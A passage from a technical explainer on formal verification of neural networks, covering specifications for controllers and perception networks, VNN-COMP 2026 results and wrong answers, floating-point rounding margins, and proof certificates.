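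In the docking benchmark, the spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. The highest initial speed is 0.396, and the limit at the nearest initial position is 0.403, so there is almost no room for loose bounds even at the start. Simulations look stable, but the set CORA computes "explodes over time". JuliaReach could prove the property after halving the range of initial velocities.

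The robot must avoid a box-shaped obstacle and end up in a box-shaped goal region. Both of its controllers have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but the developers trained the second on whole sets of inputs instead of single points. This made CORA's proof about 180 times faster, so the training method can matter as much as the choice of verifier.

The results also depend on how a tool models the loop. The pendulum benchmark updates the command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. The tool immrax assumes that the command changes continuously, and it found a violation under that assumption. In a benchmark on vertical collision avoidance, the pilot may respond to an advisory with one of several accelerations. For one initial descent rate, 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but find a violation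 if the pilot always picks the worst.

These controllers have at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, while verifiers can analyse far larger networks in isolation. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that much of the difficulty of verifying them comes from the repeated interaction between the network and the system it controls. Balancing a pole on a cart, for example, requires a new command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in ten seconds. CORA verified this benchmark only after shrinking each initial range to 40% of its width.

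### Limits that move with the input

The LinearizeNN benchmark requires an output to stay close to a function of the input, so no fixed box will do. Its network steers a taxiing aircraft, and researchers had approximated it with a set of linear formulas, each valid in one region. To use these formulas in place of the network, they need to know that the error is small. On each region, the output y must satisfy

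Ax + b + l ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + u,

where Ax + b is the linear formula and l and u are the allowed errors.

The designers added a skip connection that passes the inputs through as extra outputs. A final linear layer can then compute y − Ax − b, and the condition becomes that this result lies in the box [l, u]. For the small network, the requirement that y2 stays within 0.1 of x becomes −0.1 ≤ y2 − x ≤ 0.1. The property holds because y2 − x is always 0, although the range of y2 alone is [−1, 1].

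A linear layer alone cannot encode nonlinear conditions. In the power grid benchmark ml4acopf, a network takes electricity demand as input and predicts how to run the generators. The limits on each generator's output and on each voltage are ranges. But the power flowing into each point of the grid must also equal the power flowing out, and the formulas for these flows contain squares, sines and cosines.

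The designers built these formulas into a second part of the network, which computes how much the prediction violates each constraint. The specification then only limits the size of the violation, but the verifier has to bound the sines and cosines inside the network, so methods that handle only ReLUs no longer apply. Ladner and colleagues note that VNN-LIB 2.0 can express nonlinear operations directly. That makes the constraints easier to write and check, but the verifier still has to bound the same functions.

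### Properties that compare two runs

Monotonicity and similar properties compare two runs of a network. If an aircraft lands faster, for example, its predicted braking distance should not fall.

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) reduces such properties to ordinary queries. It adds a small network that produces the inputs to compare, feeds each input to its own copy of the main network, and adds a second small network that turns the results into a single number. The property holds if this number is never negative. The small networks need no training because their weights follow from the definition of the property.

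To test the small network's robustness over its whole input range, the combined network takes two inputs, x from −1 to 1 and a change t from −0.1 to 0.1. One copy receives x and the other receives x + t, limited to the range −1 to 1. If each output may differ by at most 0.1 between the copies, the two differences must lie in the box [−0.1, 0.1] × [−0.1, 0.1]. They do, because x changes by at most 0.1 and |x| never changes by more than x does.

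Requiring a classifier to always give nearby inputs the same class would be too strict. A chain of small steps connects any two inputs in the range, so every input would have to get the same class. Boetius and Leue describe two alternatives. One limits how much the scores may change, as in the example above. The other adds a class that means "not robust here" and requires two nearby inputs to have the same class unless at least one of them is in the added class.

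Their formula for monotonicity is stricter than the property they intend, which is that an output does not increase when one chosen input increases. The formula compares two runs of the network but lets all the other inputs differ between them. Applied to braking distance and speed, it would also compare two aircraft with the same speed and different weights. Either aircraft can count as the first, so neither braking distance may exceed the other, and the two must be equal. A network could pass only if its output depended on speed alone. Requiring both runs to share the same values for the other inputs would express the usual meaning and reduce the query from 2n inputs to n + 1.

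Each copy of the network adds its own ReLUs, so checking a property over two copies of a network with 300 ReLUs involves 600, and the number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs is squared. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can declare that the copies are identical, which may save the solver some of this work. Specialised methods also exist for particular properties.

Engineers may also not need a full proof of monotonicity. *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* uses mixed-integer programming to estimate the share of the input space where a braking-distance network is not monotonic. Ducoffe reports that this analysis took less than ten hours on a laptop.

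Urban also checks that changing only the altitude does not change the decision to land. For a runway of length 1,864, the analysis finds a counterexample with high weight, temperature, speed and wind values and a low slope value. With these inputs, the network predicts distances of about 1,656 and 1,864.15 at the two ends of the altitude range. The second exceeds the runway length, so the decision changes. This may not be a fault. Aircraft touch down faster in the thinner air at high altitude and need more runway, so an accurate network would also change its decision for some runway lengths.

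### "A stop sign is in view"

All the requirements so far start from inputs with a clear meaning, such as speed or altitude. But no known formula over pixel values defines a stop sign or a handwritten 7. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that if we had such a formula, we would not need machine learning to detect stop signs.

They propose using a second network as part of the specification. Let f be the network that drives the car, and let g be a network trained to detect stop signs. The property is:

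if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

An image x satisfies the query if g outputs "stop sign" and f outputs anything other than "decelerate". Both networks receive the same image, so an existing solver can treat them as one larger network. Xie and colleagues built a prototype on top of Marabou and tested it with networks for traffic signs and handwritten digits.

The proof covers only the stop signs that g recognizes. If g misses a sign half covered by snow, the "if" part is false, so the property holds for this image even if the car accelerates. Two networks trained on similar pictures may well miss the same signs, so the proof would leave out cases where the car is most likely to fail. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data, and preferably with a different design. This makes shared errors less likely but can't exclude them, since checking g would again require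 a definition of a stop sign.

If g makes the opposite mistake and wrongly classifies an image as a stop sign, the result is a false alarm. The solver may find such an image because it searches all possible images, most of which look like noise. Xie and colleagues suggest adding another specification network that recognises realistic images, so that the query can exclude the rest. But this network can also be wrong, and the proof doesn't cover any realistic image that it rejects.

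In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) had already tried a similar idea on an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint from camera images. They trained a small detector for properties such as "the road bends to the right". The detector receives the values of neurons near the end of the Audi network instead of the image, so the verifier only has to analyse the last few layers.

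To get useful results, Cheng and colleagues had to restrict these neurons to the range of values that occurred on the training images, which came from one section of a German motorway. A separate range for each neuron was often too loose, so they sometimes also limited the differences between neighbouring neurons. In operation, a monitor has to raise a warning whenever the values leave these limits, because the proof then no longer applies.

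With these assumptions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on such a road, and suspected that the network was at fault. The detector did little better than chance on some other properties, such as traffic in the next lane. The Audi network had probably discarded this information before its last layers because the information wasn't needed to compute a waypoint.

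Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that the proof does not cover cases where the road bends right but the detector fails to report it. If γ is the probability of such a case, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. Someone has to estimate γ from labelled images, so the guarantee is still subject to the limits of testing.

Another approach is to model the camera, so that the user doesn't have to describe images. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) does this for an aircraft that lands using a camera. One network computes a 16 × 16 pixel image from the aircraft's position and angle, and passes it to a controller with two layers of 128 neurons. The combined network's inputs are physical quantities, so the user can specify them with ordinary ranges.

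The taxiing network in LinearizeNN uses a trained image generator for the same purpose. The generator's four inputs are the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The proof covers every image that the generator can produce, which leaves out images with, for example, an unusual shadow or an obstacle that was missing from the generator's training pictures.

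Engineers can also test the whole system against requirements on the vehicle's behaviour, such as "stay near the centre line", which can be stated without referring to pixels. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, ran an experimental Boeing system in a flight simulator under varied runway conditions. They traced the failures to several causes and retrained the network, which removed some of them. But testing can't prove that no faults remain.

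### Who chooses the limits

Some limits come from outside the verification problem, such as the length of a runway or the rated output of a generator. Others are a matter of judgement, and benchmark designers also have to make their problems suitably difficult. For ml4acopf, they adjusted the allowed violation and the size of the input changes according to whether a simple search could easily find a counterexample. This makes the benchmark a useful test of verifiers, but proving that a network stays within such a limit doesn't show that the allowed violation would be acceptable on a real grid.

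According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the first guidance from the European and US aviation authorities calls for verification against a formal specification and evidence of stable behaviour across all operating conditions. The paper notes that proofs for collision avoidance networks cover selected properties, but nobody has used these methods to show that a network agrees with the original lookup table everywhere. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators could also supply reference networks for perception. This would prevent manufacturers from choosing a lenient detector, but they would all inherit the reference network's blind spots.

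Even an exact proof is of little use if the requirement is wrong. ACAS Xu property 2 was too strict because it ruled out behaviour that its creators later accepted. Other requirements are too easy to satisfy. One fairness property in Boetius and Leue's paper requires the same decision for two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as sex. Any network that never receives this attribute satisfies the property, even if the attribute can be inferred from other inputs. Boetius and Leue call the criterion overly simplistic.

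An easy test for such weaknesses is to verify the same property for an obviously inadequate system. For example, a network that always gives the same output passes many range properties, and a car that ignores the car in front passes the five-second test. If the inadequate system passes, the requirement needs a narrower range, a longer time limit or a second property that rules out that system.

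## How far can a verifier's answer be trusted?

Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network on the counterexample, but a proof depends on the verifier. The proof is valid only if the verifier read the network and the property correctly, computed valid bounds, considered cases that cover the whole input set, and made no rounding errors that invalidate the result.

Suppose a bug makes a verifier treat every undecided ReLU as inactive. For the small network with x in [−1, 1], it would compute that y1 is always 0 and wrongly report a proof that y1 never exceeds 0.5. Running the network at x = 1 exposes the mistake, but on a large network such an input may be as hard to find as any other counterexample.

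### The 2026 competition

The best public evidence about verifiers' reliability comes from VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues report the results of the 2026 edition, which had 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the regular track.

All tools receive networks and properties in the same formats, and the organisers run the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Entrants can choose a machine with many processor cores or one with a graphics card, and ten of the 13 tools used a graphics card. Each problem has a time limit, but faster answers earn no extra points. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080.

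| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
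| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems. Its developers, Zhou and colleagues, note that it also won every edition from 2021 to 2025. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, it solved 2,575 problems in a smaller regular track, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437. PyRAT came third in score, with 2,092 problems solved.

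A tool's competition ranking is a rough guide to how it will do on someone else's network. Entrants propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones belong in the regular track. α,β-CROWN's team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in 2026. Some developers, including NNV's, also tune their tools to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT runs without such tuning.

### Which errors the scoring catches

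A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so answering raises a tool's score on average only if the tool is right more than 15 times out of 16. But a benchmark score can't fall below zero, so once a tool has lost all its points on a benchmark, further errors there don't affect its score. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers, 86 on a sentence-classification benchmark and eight on SoundnessBench. If it had answered "unknown" in all 94 cases, its score would have been about 140 points higher and it would have finished third.

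The last column of the table combines false answers with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's 955 wrong answers include invalid counterexamples, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares them for output. This fault is serious but much less dangerous than claiming false proofs, because running the network on the counterexample exposes the error immediately.

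The organisers usually notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A proof that nobody refutes earns full points, however the tool arrived at it. SobolBox, whose proofs rest only on sampling, received credit for 204 proofs in 2026. On the image-generation benchmark cGAN, it received credit for nine, one more than α,β-CROWN.

ACT's result on small vision transformers is harder to judge. It reported proofs for all 200 problems, and α,β-CROWN for 123. The benchmark's designers removed problems for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and warn that the remaining ones may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may have been better here, but on a benchmark about distorted digits, where eight properties were false, it found one valid counterexample and gave wrong answers for the other seven.

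Agreement between tools is stronger evidence when the tools work differently. Tools based on bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and learned conflicts all found the 139 proofs on the ACAS Xu networks. Agreement between SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN is weaker evidence, because both use the same library to compute bounds and a bug in it could cause errors in both.

### Rounding

Many proofs apply to an idealised network that never rounds, but the deployed network rounds its results at almost every step. Roy and colleagues call this mismatch a well-known challenge.

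Suppose a network's output is the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and must not exceed 0.6. In exact arithmetic the sum is 0.6, so the property holds. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, which exceeds the limit, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6, which is within it.

Two machines that run the same network may add numbers in different orders or implement an operation differently. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on the machine where the verifier ran but not on the one where the organisers checked them. They had not seen this in earlier competitions.

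The verifier's own calculations also involve rounding, so a bound that should be 1.5000001 might come out as 1.4999999. A verifier can prevent such errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say its results are sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. They don't extend this claim to graphics cards, which PyRAT can use to analyse large networks.

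### What a safety margin buys

Suppose a deployed version of the small network can differ from the exact one by up to 0.0001 in each output. In exact arithmetic, the largest value of y1 is 1. The table shows what this means for four upper limits on y1.

| Limit on y1 | Exact network | Deployed network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | property holds | property holds, since y1 is at most 1.0001 |
| 1 | property holds | y1 may reach 1.0001 and break the limit |
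| 0.99995 | x = 1 breaks the limit | y1 may be only 0.9999 at x = 1, which is allowed |
| 0.9 | x = 1 breaks the limit | x = 1 breaks the limit on every machine |

The answers for the two middle limits are fragile because the exact maximum is within 0.0001 of each. In general, if the deployed output differs from the exact one by at most δ, proving that the exact output stays below u − δ guarantees that the deployed output stays below u. The user only has to change the query from y1 > u to y1 > u − δ.

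This moves every face of a safe box inwards by δ and every face of an unsafe box outwards by δ. The small network stays in S with a margin of 0.5 and avoids A with a margin of 0.15, so errors of 0.0001 don't matter. The thermostat's required output of exactly 0 allows no margin, because shrinking the box [0, 0] leaves nothing. The designers would have to allow a small range around 0 or instead require that the heater be off.

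With a margin of δ = 0.0001, the verifier can no longer prove y1 ≤ 1, even though this limit holds in exact arithmetic. The user also needs a δ large enough to cover the rounding errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, a single rounding changes a number by up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its size. For a node that adds 50 products, the errors can add up to about 3 × 10⁻⁶ times the sum of the products' absolute values. The next layer multiplies these errors by its weights, so the worst case for a deep network can be far larger than the errors that usually occur. Measuring the errors on sample inputs gives a smaller δ, but then the guarantee again depends on testing.

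### Borderline counterexamples

Because of the hardware differences, Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 competition twice. Under the first rule, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property on the organisers' machine, with no tolerance. Under the second, they also accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to 0.000001. Neither α,β-CROWN nor nnenum gave a wrong answer under either rule.

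| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, with tolerance | Source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | sentence classification |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 pictures |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | indoor pictures from a moving camera |

The counts rise because accepting more counterexamples refutes more proofs, but the additional refuted proofs were not necessarily all false. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance changes the problem and can make a true property appear violated. If the input range had a tolerance, for example, x = 1.000001 would "refute" the true property that the small network's y1 never exceeds 1.

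Scoring without a tolerance also had problems, because contradictory answers sometimes both received credit. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples. There were only 200 problems, so at least 19 must have been counted as both proved and violated. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs became wrong answers, and its score fell from 100 to zero. On large networks, NNV can also use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so some of its proofs may not have been proofs in the usual sense.

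In 2026, the organisers introduced a compromise. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the allowed range. If the network's output on a fixed reference setup also meets the query exactly, the counterexample is valid and can refute other tools' proofs. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but its counterexample can't refute another tool's proof.

For the small network and the query y1 > 1, the input x = 1 is such a borderline case. Its output is exactly 1, which doesn't satisfy the query but falls within the tolerance. A tool that returns x = 1 would receive 10 points, and so would a tool that correctly proves the property. The rule avoids penalizing tools for tiny numerical differences, but it sometimes rewards contradictory answers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that using fixed reference software makes the results reproducible but can't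 settle the borderline cases for every machine.

### Tests with known answers

If nobody knows whether a property holds, a false proof can go unnoticed. Some benchmarks include problems with counterexamples that ordinary attacks can find, but an unsound tool could still avoid detection by running the same attacks and answering "proved" whenever they fail.

SoundnessBench closes this gap with counterexamples that attacks rarely find. Its 2025 competition version had 50 problems, each with a hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 but reported 12 of the other problems as proved, and CORA found none and reported 18 as proved. All 30 reported proofs were false, yet the scoring without a tolerance counted them as correct. The organisers plan to explore using known answers to settle such cases.

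A benchmark in which every property is false can't show whether a tool can prove a true one. The 2026 version had 60 problems, and five tools each proved 14 of them. α,β-CROWN also found 45 counterexamples and answered the remaining problem wrongly, its only error in the regular track. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers. CORA proved 14 and left the other 46 open, a clear improvement on its 18 false proofs the year before.

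SAT ReLU tests both kinds of answer. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built it from 100 random 3-SAT formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, with up to 100 variables each. Every formula becomes a network with one hidden layer and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 if the inputs satisfy the formula, and the second is positive unless every input is 0 or 1. The query asks for

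y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0,

which is an unsafe box with two infinite limits. The network enters it exactly when the formula has a solution.

For a satisfiable formula, the counterexamples are isolated points. If a variable has to be 1, setting it to 0.999 makes the second output positive, so a search has to find the right combination of zeros and ones. For an unsatisfiable formula, the verifier has to exclude every combination and all the values in between.

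In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 problems correctly. CORA got 99 right and one wrong. PyRAT gave no wrong answers. It found all 50 solutions and proved 39 of the unsatisfiable cases, up from 9 in 2025. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers, which reduced its score on this benchmark to zero.

Developers can also look for errors when they don't know the correct answer. ACT compares the bounds it computes with the network's actual outputs on sample inputs. If a verifier computes an upper bound of 0.9 for y1, for example, the output at x = 1 reveals a bug. But checking samples can miss a bound that is wrong only for rare inputs, and ACT still gave ten wrong answers in 2026.

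### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could record each proof in a certificate. A second, much simpler program would then check each step without repeating the search. The user would have to trust the checker, but not the large and heavily optimised verifier.

The two-case proof that the small network avoids the unsafe box B = [0.9, 1] × [−0.1, 0.1] could serve as a short certificate. It would record the split at x = 0 and a contradiction for each case. When x ≥ 0, for example, the network gives y1 − y2 = 0, but adding B's limits y1 ≥ 0.9 and −y2 ≥ −0.1 gives y1 − y2 ≥ 0.8.

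The checker has to confirm that the two cases cover all inputs, that each constraint follows from the network or the query, and that the sums are correct. It can do this with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic introduces no rounding errors.

Larger proofs work the same way, except that the verifier may have to multiply the constraints by suitable numbers before adding them. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The verifier has to find the multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply and add.

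A certificate of this kind can be large because it needs a contradiction for every case that remains after the verifier has split ReLUs. Reluplex split ReLUs about 1.5 million times to prove property 1 for 41 ACAS Xu networks. With 300 multipliers per case and eight bytes per multiplier, the certificates for these proofs would take up about 3.7 GB. Better bounds reduce the number of cases and therefore the size of the certificate.

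Research on such certificates is growing. Ladner and colleagues cite work by Isac and colleagues (2022), Elboher and colleagues (2025), and NeuralSAT's developers, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2026). Requiring certificates for UNSAT answers is a long-term goal of VNN-COMP, but its scoring does not yet use them, so the competition does not compare how much time certificates add or how many of each tool's proofs they could cover.

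Verification of ordinary software is more advanced than that of neural networks. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) describes a competition that evaluates both verifiers and validators, which are programs that check the evidence verifiers produce.

For neural networks, the checker also needs an exact definition of the problem. Roy and colleagues note that the lack of formal semantics in VNN-LIB 1.0 hindered the development of certificates. Version 2.0 formally defines the meaning of the query but not of the operations in the ONNX file, so the verifier and the checker could misread an operation in the same way. A certificate that assumes real arithmetic also doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network, so the user still needs a margin.
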